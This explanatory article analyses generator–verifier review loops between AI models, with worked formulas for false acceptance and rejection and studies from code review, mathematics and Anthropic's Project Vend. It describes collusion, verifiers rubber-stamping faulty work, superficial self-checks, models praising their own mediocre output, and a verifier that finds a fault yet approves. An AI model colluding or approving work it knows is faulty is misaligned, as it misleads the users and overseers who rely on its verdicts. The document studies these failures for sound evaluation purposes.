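# Collusion and perpetual disagreement in review loops between AI models

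## How a generator–verifier review loop works

In a review loop, one AI model, the generator, does a piece of work, and another, the verifier, checks it and sends it back to the generator for changes until it passes. The verifier usually gives reasons for its verdict. Both are usually large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work may be a program, a report, a web page or the answer to a maths problem. Most loops also have a round limit, a fixed number of rounds after which the system stops even if the work has not passed.

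Such a loop can fail in two opposite ways. The verifier may approve faulty work, sometimes because it approves nearly everything. In the worst case, called collusion, the two models depart from the checking rule together in a way that defeats the purpose of the check. The opposite failure is perpetual disagreement, in which the verifier keeps rejecting the work and the generator keeps revising it without getting any closer to approval.

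### One loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a short function in the programming language Python. It should return the average of a list of numbers, and it should return `None`, Python's marker for "no value", when the list is empty. The generator's first draft is one line of arithmetic:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For the list 2, 4, 9 this gives 5, which is right. For an empty list it divides zero by zero, and Python halts with an error.

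The verifier receives the task and the draft. If it does its job, it returns a rejection together with a reason: the function crashes on an empty list, where the task asks for `None`. The reason matters because a bare rejection would leave the generator to guess what to change. *SWE Review*, a 2026 project on AI review of software fixes, uses both parts of the verdict: the approval decision determines whether the system makes another attempt, and a structured diagnosis goes back to guide the revision. With the reason in hand, the generator adds a guard:

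```
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The verifier examines the new version, finds that it meets the task, and approves. The loop stops after two drafts and two verdicts.

Loops in practical use have the same skeleton with more attached to it. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described one that builds whole web applications. Before any code existed for a given feature, the generator and the verifier negotiated what "done" would mean; for one part of a game-making program the agreement ran to 27 criteria. The verifier then operated the running application through a browser, clicking as a user would, and scored it. Each criterion had a threshold, and a single score below threshold failed the work and sent detailed feedback to the generator for the next round. The engineer kept the two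 roles apart because models asked to grade their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separation did not remove the leniency, but making a standalone verifier sceptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of itself. (This is one engineer's judgement from practice, not a measured effect.)

### The two error rates

A verifier can be wrong about the averaging function in two ways. It can approve the first draft despite the crash, which is a false acceptance. It can also make a false rejection by turning down the second version, for instance because the function does not skip words mixed in with the numbers, a requirement the task never mentioned.

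The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty work that the verifier approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) uses these terms for AI reviewers that give a yes-or-no verdict on programs. If a verifier reviews 100 drafts of functions like this one, 20 of them faulty, and approves 5 of the 20, its false acceptance rate is 25%. If it rejects 8 of the 80 correct drafts, its false rejection rate is 10%.

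Neither error rate means much alone, because a verifier can avoid every false rejection by approving everything, or let no faults through by rejecting everything. Measuring either rate also requires knowing, independently of the verifier, which drafts are faulty. Finding that out is easy for a three-line function, which anyone can run on an empty list, but may take days for a change touching forty files in a commercial product. Error rates therefore come mostly from benchmarks with known answers and seldom from live use.

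### How a loop can end

With a round limit in place, a loop has four possible endings:

| | The verifier approves | The verifier still rejects at the round limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is correct** | The guarded function passes | The guarded function is ready, but the verifier keeps asking for changes |
| **The work is faulty** | The function that crashes on an empty list passes | The crash is still there, and the verifier still objects to it |

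The user sees only the verifier's verdict. An approval looks the same whether the function works or crashes, and each extra round gives the verifier another chance to miss a remaining fault and approve the function. A rejection at the round limit is just as ambiguous, because the generator may have failed to fix a real fault or there may have been no fault to fix.

Designers often give little thought to the rule for handling work that the verifier keeps rejecting. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes the usual practice as a single integer, `max_iterations`. The loop runs for that many rounds and returns its last output. Under this rule, the crashing function reaches the user even though the verifier objected every time, and nothing marks it as rejected unless the system passes along the last verdict. The last draft is also not always the best one. The engineer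 at Anthropic, who ran 5 to 15 rounds per web design, regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run.

Other loops stop only when the reviewers approve. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose coding agent, Codex, reviews its own changes, requests further reviews from other agents, answers the feedback and repeats "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". This rule does not by itself end the loop if a reviewer never approves.

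### Where the pattern came from

Early review loops mostly had a single model check its own work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and revised it using the feedback, for at most four rounds. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation. Mathematics was an exception, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% on school maths problems and GPT-3.5's score not changing. The problem was the checking, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Only 74.8% of ChatGPT's first answers were right, so if the 94% covers the same problems, it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

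Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some well-known gains from self-correction had depended on using the known right answer to decide when to stop. This amounted to giving the model a verifier that made no errors, so a correct draft never went back for revision. With this verifier, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 slipped to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 problems. A survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model alone had succeeded on general tasks, though correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available.

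Those models are out of date, and the "cannot" in the 2023 title no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, where a second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors. Results on harder general reasoning were more mixed. On multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 introduced slightly more errors than it fixed.

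Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and separated the two effects of a revision. If *A* is the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Llama-3.1-8B initially got 17.4% of the maths problems right. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, raising its accuracy by 25.5 points. A model that started at 95% with the same two rates would lose about 16 points, because most of its answers would already be right. Across Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on a reading-comprehension benchmark and in 10 of 28 on school maths. The formula also applies to a loop with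 a separate verifier, where false rejections send good work back for revision, which may spoil it. As generators improve, frequent false rejections become more harmful than frequent false acceptances.

### How common these loops are now

AI models check each other most visibly in software, because much of the process is public. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and reviewers comment on it before anyone merges it into the project. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed. Their dataset, from August 2026, contains 248,641 of them, or 8.8% of the 2.83 million agent-written pull requests they could identify.

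The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both figures include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review. Copilot, GitHub's own assistant, reviewed its own changes in 166,442 pull requests, four-fifths of the same-product group. The number of AI-reviewed pull requests grew abruptly, from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

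The median time from opening a pull request to its first AI review was 1.2 minutes when one product reviewed another's code and 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own. The gap probably reflects which reviewers are in each group, since Copilot makes up most of the same-product group and takes a median of 17.7 minutes to start. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also had usable timestamps for only 31.9% of the same-product pairs, compared with 79.2% of the cross-product pairs. The data therefore don't show that products give their own code more care.

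Their method finds AI involvement through signatures, such as a line of text that an agent adds to its pull requests or a vendor-controlled account. It misses agents that leave no signature and those whose signature disappears when a project condenses its history. The researchers also excluded 38% of their candidate pull requests, nearly all because the only evidence was the name of a branch, which any user can choose. The counts are therefore minimums, and the 8.8% describes only the pull requests whose authorship left a trace. The signatures identify products, not the models inside them, so a "cross-product" review may be a model checking its own output if both products use the same model. The dataset contains no private code, and a single AI review is enough to include a pull request, whether or not a revision and second verdict followed.

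Those records also don't show human reviewers, a gap that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) partly fills. It examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Only 38.6% received any review. Of those, AI alone reviewed 58.8%, humans alone 10.1%, and both together 31.1%. AI, alone or with humans, therefore reviewed about a third of the pull requests in this sample, roughly four times the share in the larger dataset, which also includes less popular projects. The human share somewhat overstates human judgement, since 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent.

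For private code the evidence is thinner. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months with agents doing almost all the reviewing and human review optional, but that was a deliberate experiment. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a broader survey, the AI Code Review Report 2026 by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In it, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The 47% is best read as a rough indication that the practice is common. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, although 58% said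 they understand the intent of such code without following every detail.

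## What an approval tells you about the work

A verifier's approval is informative if approved work is more likely to be correct than the generator's work in general. Three numbers determine how informative a single approval is: the share of drafts that are correct before review (*p*), the false acceptance rate (*a*) and the false rejection rate (*r*).

### The value of a single approval

Take 1,000 drafts, 700 of them correct, and a lenient verifier that approves 75% of faulty drafts and rejects only 4% of correct ones. It passes 672 correct drafts and 225 faulty ones, so 74.9% of the approved work is correct. In general,

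share of approved work that is correct = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

A strict verifier that approves 1% of faulty drafts and rejects 60% of correct ones would pass 280 correct drafts and 3 faulty ones, so 98.9% of the drafts it approved would be correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, calls the difference between this share and *p* the verifier gain. In these hypothetical examples, the lenient verifier's gain is 4.9 percentage points and the strict one's is 28.9.

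The gain is zero when the verifier approves faulty and correct drafts at the same rate (*a* = 1 − *r*). Substituting 1 − *r* for *a* reduces the formula to *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*), which equals *p*. This holds whether the shared rate is 95% or 5%, so a verifier that rejects nearly everything at random looks far more rigorous than one that approves nearly everything without checking, but is equally uninformative.

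*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in terms of odds: an approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*. The drafts in the example start at odds of 7 to 3. An approval from the lenient verifier multiplies those odds by 1.28, and one from the strict verifier multiplies them by 40. The strict verifier's multiplier is high mainly because its false acceptance rate is low. Halving its false rejections would raise the multiplier to 70, while cutting its false acceptances to one in a thousand would raise it to 400.

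The share of drafts that are correct before review matters just as much. If only 1% are correct, as can happen on very hard problems, a draft approved by the same strict verifier has a 29% chance of being correct. An error rate measured on easy tasks is therefore little help by itself in deciding how far to trust approvals on hard ones.

A user learns most from the strict verifier's rare approvals and the lenient verifier's rare rejections. Of the drafts that the lenient verifier rejects, 73% are faulty, compared with 41% of those that the strict verifier rejects and 30% of all drafts.

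### Revising until the verifier approves

The formula covers one verdict on one draft. In a review loop, the next draft is a revision of the rejected one, so its chance of being correct is no longer *p*. Accounting for the revision takes two more rates from Zhang's formula, the repair rate *f* (how often a faulty draft is fixed) and the spoiling rate *b* (how often a correct draft is broken). *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models the loop with the same four rates, *a*, *r*, *f* and *b*.

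Let *C* be the probability that the loop ends with a correct approved draft when the current draft is correct, and *F* the same probability when the current draft is faulty. A correct draft either passes at once or goes back for a revision that may break it. A faulty draft contributes only if the verifier rejects it, since an approval would end the loop with the fault inside. Hence

*C* = (1 − *r*) + *r* × [(1 − *b*) × *C* + *b* × *F*]

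*F* = (1 − *a*) × [*f* × *C* + (1 − *f*) × *F*]

Suppose revision repairs half of the faulty drafts and breaks a tenth of the correct ones (*f* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1). For the lenient verifier, the second equation reduces to *F* = *C*/7, and the first then gives *C* = 0.996 and *F* = 0.142. If 70% of first drafts are correct, then 0.7 × 0.996 + 0.3 × 0.142 = 74.0% of approved work is correct. For the strict verifier, *C* = 0.997 and *F* = 0.977, so 99.1% of approved work is correct. Replacing (1 − *r*) with 1 in the first equation and adding 1 to the right side of the second turns them into equations for the average number of reviews.

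| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 75% | 1% |
| False rejection rate | 4% | 60% |
| Correct, of work approved at the first review | 74.9% | 98.9% |
| Correct, of all work eventually approved | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Average number of reviews | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Still rejected after five reviews | under 0.1% | 17% |

The lenient verifier's loop ends slightly below its single-review figure. Most of the drafts it sends back are faulty, and revision repairs only half of those, so 61% of the revised drafts are correct. A revised draft that the verifier then approves has a 67% chance of being correct, which is lower than the chance for an unreviewed first draft. Revising every draft once without a verifier would do better, at 78%, provided the generator revised equally well without the verifier's reasons.

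The strict verifier's approvals are reliable, but they take three times as many reviews. With a limit of five reviews, about one job in six runs out of rounds and ends in rejection, but about two-thirds of the final drafts in those jobs are correct.

These results depend on revision leaving most correct answers intact, which it may not do. In six of the eight settings that Wu and colleagues examined, many of them deliberate stress tests, revision broke between 62% and 94% of correct answers. Raising *b* to 0.6 in the worked example leaves 98% of the strict verifier's approved work correct, because the verifier catches most of the damage, but the average job now needs 4.8 reviews. A loop that ignores the verdicts lacks this protection. On school maths problems, with a revision prompt deliberately mismatched to the task, five compulsory rounds of revision reduced the share of correct answers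 from 70.0% to 11.6%. Stopping once most of eight verdicts on a draft were approvals kept the share at 69.0%.

### Submitting the same fault again

Some faults are beyond the generator's ability to repair. If it resubmits such a draft with the fault intact, and each verdict is an independent draw, the chance of an approval within *n* reviews is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

If a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 5%, a fault has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent reviews and a 64% chance in twenty. Repeated review can therefore let a fault through even when the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

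The chance of a wrong approval may also rise from round to round. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can find drafts that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. When that happens, the verifier's error rate on isolated drafts understates its error rate inside the loop.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how false approvals accumulated in six models answering questions about medical images. At each of up to five turns, a fresh verifier judged the current answer, and its verdict and explanation went into the generator's next prompt. By the fifth turn, between 75.9% and 98.5% of the runs that began with a wrong answer had received at least one false approval, depending on the model. The verifiers often accepted wrong answers, at a rate of 25% to 57% per turn if verdicts were independent and the answers stayed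 wrong throughout. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points. The test used two datasets, and false approvals would accumulate more slowly with a stricter verifier.

Independent verdicts would also eventually end every disagreement. A verifier that independently rejected correct work 60% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of rejecting the same correct draft ten times in a row. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) makes a similar assumption about loops in which a formal checking program judges the generator's work. If errors shrink with a fixed probability δ at each step, the loop eventually finishes, after about 4/δ steps.

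Perpetual disagreement therefore needs a cause that persists from one round to the next. The verifier that rejected the averaging function for not skipping words mixed in with the numbers would reject every version that lacked this feature, however often the generator resubmitted it. A false rejection rate of 60% could mean that every correct draft has a 60% chance of rejection at each review, or that the verifier will always reject six correct drafts in ten and always approve the other four. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated verdicts on the same draft.

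### Whether verdicts are independent

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) collects such repeated verdicts by having several copies of one model vote on an answer. If too few approve, the generator produces a new answer. Watts and Sokol tested the system on two small tasks with older models. In one, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong solution to a maths problem, and 62 of 100 final answers were wrong. In the other, an attacker tried to extract a password from a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5, and 11 of 50 replies revealed part of it.

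They collected 50 verdicts on each of these responses and used them to predict in two ways how much approved work would be bad. The first prediction applied the formula for approved work with one approval rate for all good answers and another for all bad ones, which assumes that every bad answer is equally likely to be approved. The second used each answer's own measured approval rate. They then ran the system with six checkers until it had approved 1,000 answers on each task.

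| Share of approved answers that were bad | Predicted, equal approval rates | Predicted, answer by answer | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% (13.4–17.8%) |
| Password | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% (2.3–4.5%) |

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its approval rates reproduce the equal-rates predictions only with a threshold of three. Treating all bad answers alike did not make the prediction worse on the maths problem. On the password task it made the prediction too optimistic, and by more than the table suggests, because the bot happened to give fewer unsafe replies during the run than in the first sample. The checkers let through 32 of the 168 unsafe replies they saw, or 19%, compared with the roughly 8% predicted by equal approval rates and a threshold of three. Some of the gap may be sampling error, since the approval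 rate for unsafe replies was estimated from only 11 of them.

The two predictions differ much more when the system requires more approvals. The equal-rates version predicts that reaching one bad answer in a trillion on the password task would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked answer, while the answer-by-answer version predicts 160 times as much. Both predictions extrapolate from a single attack prompt and assume, as Watts and Sokol's proof does, that the answer the checkers approve most often is good. If some bad answer always passes, adding checkers can't remove it.

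Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why the divergence grows. The faults that survive one check are disproportionately those the verifier tends to miss, so each further check faces faults that are harder to catch. In Han's example, half the drafts are correct, and the verifier approves every correct draft and 30% of faulty ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of drafts approved five times in a row would be correct. If two verdicts on the same faulty draft have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be, and the share of faulty drafts would be about twenty times higher than under independence.

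Faults that a verifier can never detect also limit how reliable approved work can be. In the running example, where 70% of drafts are correct, suppose the verifier never rejects correct work but always passes the same tenth of the faulty drafts. However many approvals a draft needs, the share of approved drafts that are correct cannot then exceed 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 96%.

Requiring more approvals can even lower the share of approved work that is correct if some correct drafts always risk rejection. In another of Han's examples, that share peaks at 78.7% with five required approvals and falls to 62.3% with twenty, because correct drafts are rejected faster than drafts with undetectable faults. All these figures come from theory and synthetic data, and the 0.3 is an assumption. The correlation between real verdicts will vary with the verifier and the task.

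Correlation has the opposite effect on resubmission, where a single approval is enough, because a verifier that has rejected a fault once is likely to reject it again. Under the same kind of model, with an average false acceptance rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, a verifier would approve about 25% of unrepaired faults within twenty submissions, compared with 64% if its verdicts were independent. The same consistency makes a second approval less reassuring than the first and a mistaken rejection hard to overturn.

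### Approved proofs in the hands of mathematicians

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, is a review loop with a round limit, in which a verifier checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians graded the answers that the verifier had approved, and their grades are a rare measurement of the quality of approved work in real use.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran the agent in December 2025 on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians were able to give 200 of them a definite grade, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

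The verifier gain can't be computed from these figures, because Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 488 problems without a returned answer had a correct draft that the verifier rejected. The figures do show that at least 22% of failed attempts ended in an approval, which is the rate (137 of 625) if none of the 488 had a correct draft. This rate is for whole loops, and the rate for a single verdict may have been much lower. A verifier that approved 5% of faulty drafts would approve about 22% of them within five submissions if the faults were never repaired. The human grading was also imperfect, since most of the mathematicians in the first pass worked quickly and were not specialists in the problem's field.

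The 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the point show a different weakness. Aletheia had not received the database's conventions for technical terms, and it often chose a valid interpretation that made the problem trivial. If the verifier interprets the problem the same way, approving the answer is correct by its own standard. The error rates in the formula depend on how "correct" is defined, and the verifier's definition may differ from the user's.

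The agent's answers were much more reliable on easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports results with a stronger underlying model from January 2026. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, with 96% accuracy. It answered fewer than 60% of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. The stronger model explains some of the difference from the Erdős results. Another reason, based on the formula, may be that fewer drafts are correct on harder problems, which makes the same verifier's approvals less reliable.

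In February 2026, Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions of the agent on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from working mathematicians' own research, and put each answer through a further AI check (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). Both versions returned answers to the same six problems. Most of the experts consulted accepted four of the six answers from one version and five from the other, though two of seven experts dissented on one of the five. The system revised one proof after the extra check rated it fixable, but experts still found a critical flaw.

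In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a loop of proving and verifying agents on 18 research projects. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of zero, but they are measuring the share of approved proofs that were faulty, whereas the false acceptance rate, as used here, is the share of faulty candidates that were approved. Even if the 17 proofs count as independent trials, the result is compatible with a true failure share of up to about 16% among approved proofs, at 95% confidence. It also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

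Models have improved a great deal since the Erdős run, and mechanical checking has become more common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems, all with certificates from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Such a checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives, but it would still have passed the 50 answers to misread Erdős problems if someone had formalised them with the same misreadings.

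## Why verifiers approve faulty work

A verifier that approves nearly every draft may be working well if nearly every draft is correct. Suppose two verifiers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 960 are correct, and each approves 950. The careful one approves 945 correct drafts and 5 of the 40 faulty ones, so its false acceptance rate is 12.5% and its false rejection rate is 1.6%. The careless one approves 912 correct drafts and 38 faulty ones, which is 95% of each group.

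The careless verifier rubber-stamps work, approving it at nearly the same rate whether it is correct or faulty. Its false acceptance rate (95%) and false rejection rate (5%) add up to 100%, so by the earlier formula its approvals give no information about whether the work is correct. The careful verifier's two rates add up to about 14%.

In live use, a verifier's approval rate alone seldom shows whether it is approving faulty work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop in which one instance of Claude, named Claudius, dealt with customers and another, named Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved refusal, so the high approval rate could reflect rubber-stamping or reasonable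 judgement.

After Cash took over as the shop's chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

A verifier can approve faulty work because it does not check for the fault, because it checks and misses it, or because it finds the fault but excuses it. In the case of the averaging function that crashes on an empty list, the verifier might never consider that input. It might consider it and wrongly conclude that the function returns `None`. Or it might notice the crash and decide that nobody will ever pass in an empty list. The approval is the same in all three cases, but telling a verifier to test more thoroughly would do little to prevent the third.

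### Approving without looking

Approving an answer with no content is the clearest sign that a verifier isn't examining the work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the verifiers that grade answers during model training, reports tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these answers and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1 accepted 6.0%. These are old models and the answers were designed to fool them, so the rates are weak evidence of how verifiers handle ordinary work.

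Recent agents rarely skip checking altogether. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agents checked their own work, with no separate verifier. After reaching a complete solution, they ran at least one relevant check in 99.53% of cases.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its runs, only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the run. This appears to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true because an agent can edit many times and test once at the end.

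Agents can also run checks that don't cover everything the task requires. When Zhang and colleagues sent agents a reminder after each edit, the agents ran commands within two turns at least 90% of the time. But one agent confirmed that a document compiled and didn't notice that it contained word substitutions the task did not allow. Another confirmed that a database query gave the right output but overlooked the task's requirement on running time. On a set of TerminalBench tasks, the reminders raised average accuracy by 3.5 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on their form. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, one form raised accuracy by 3.6 points and the other lowered it by 0.3.

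Separate verifiers have the same weakness. The engineer at Anthropic whose loop built web applications found that the verifier used the application but tended to test it superficially and neglect edge cases, so it missed subtler bugs in the parts it didn't use.

### Looking and missing the fault

Luo and colleagues restored each agent's first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official grader on it, which let them separate missed faults from skipped checks. The agents' own checks had detected 61.43% of the incorrect solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, partly because few first solutions were correct (roughly three in ten, as implied by the other rates). When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time. AI judges decided when each solution was complete and what the agent's check had concluded, so the percentages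 also depend on those judgments.

The most detailed study of models judging other models' work is an older one, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). It used 366 incorrect programs that students had written for 69 Python assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote comments to help the students fix them. All 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid, meaning that they made a wrong suggestion or described code the student had not written.

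Most of the models correctly accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but also wrongly accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones. The lenient verifier in the earlier worked examples is about as accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 4%. In the study, 92.4% of the comments were valid, and approval from such a verifier would raise the chance that a comment is valid to only 94.0%.

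The verifiers were lenient even though they had the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program and the test results. They also had instructions to identify the student's mistakes first and to write an analysis of each comment before classifying it, so a lack of instruction doesn't easily explain their leniency.

Overall accuracy hides how often a verifier approves faulty work. If 92.4% of comments are valid, a verifier that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right 90.6% of the time, which is less accurate than approving every comment.

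#### Letting a minority veto

Combining the 14 verdicts by majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most verifiers missed the faults in the rest. Jain and colleagues instead rejected a comment if any four verifiers rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, but 69% of the invalid comments still passed. They also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a team without labels would not know where to set it.

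Letting any single verifier veto a comment would not have solved the problem either. The 14 verifiers unanimously approved 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures), and no voting rule could have caught those. They unanimously approved only about 58% of the valid comments, so the veto could have rejected up to 42% of them.

#### Correcting for known leniency

The study's other remedy leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the estimate of how good a generator is. If *q* is the share of a generator's work that a verifier approves, and *p*, *a* and *r* are again the share that is correct and the false acceptance and false rejection rates, then

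*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, and so *p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

Suppose a verifier with *a* = 75% and *r* = 4% approves 92% of a new generator's comments. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.21, so about 81% of the comments are valid. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts this estimate by almost five points. If a verifier approves everything, the denominator is zero and the approval rate can't be used to estimate how many comments are valid.

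Jain and colleagues reduced this fragility by using all the verifiers at once. They estimated 42 unknowns from 196 approval rates, one for each pairing of a generator with a verifier. The unknowns were each generator's share of valid comments and each verifier's two error rates. A penalty kept the estimates close to the human labels where those existed. Without any labels, the largest error in a generator's estimated share of valid comments was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one generator, the method matched the best voting rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts. Labels for five generators reduced the error to 1.2 points but left only one labelled generator to test on.

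The method assumes that a verifier's error rates are the same for every generator. If a new generator makes subtler mistakes, the correction will be too small. The method also can't identify which approved comments are wrong.

#### How general the leniency is

Python exercises for beginners are one narrow domain, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Results elsewhere vary. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, and cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of maths problems. But it also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

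| Verifier and task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model, comments on student programs | over 75% | under 4% | about 79% |
| Four-vote veto, same comments | 69.1% | 4.5% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same comments | 46.5% | 16.2% | 62.7% |
| Language model, maths answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 49.8% |
| Agents checking their own work, TerminalBench | up to 38.6% | up to 9.8% | up to 48.3% |
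| AceMath-7B-RM, corrupted maths answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 41.2% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the verifiers from the table, but every sum is below 100%, so none of them simply approves everything. Of the 14 models in the student study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments and also the most valid ones, so part of its apparent skill at finding faults is a greater tendency to reject.

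Sometimes a verifier misses a fault because it lacks a fact. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Closer attention to the draft would have helped only if it led one of the agents to look up the law. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots.

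### Finding the fault and giving way

A verifier can also identify a fault correctly and approve the work anyway. The engineer at Anthropic saw this in early runs of the web-application loop. The verifier would report a legitimate problem, decide it was minor without any pushback from the generator, and approve the work. The account does not include a count of these cases.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured something similar in fact-checking. The verifier reads a claim and evidence, then returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models read both parts and returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

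Four more recent models picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases when given 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, although the prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail and forbade picking a side on such claims. Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers met validity conditions set in advance said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. They said yes for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was right, so they were not just agreeing with the question.

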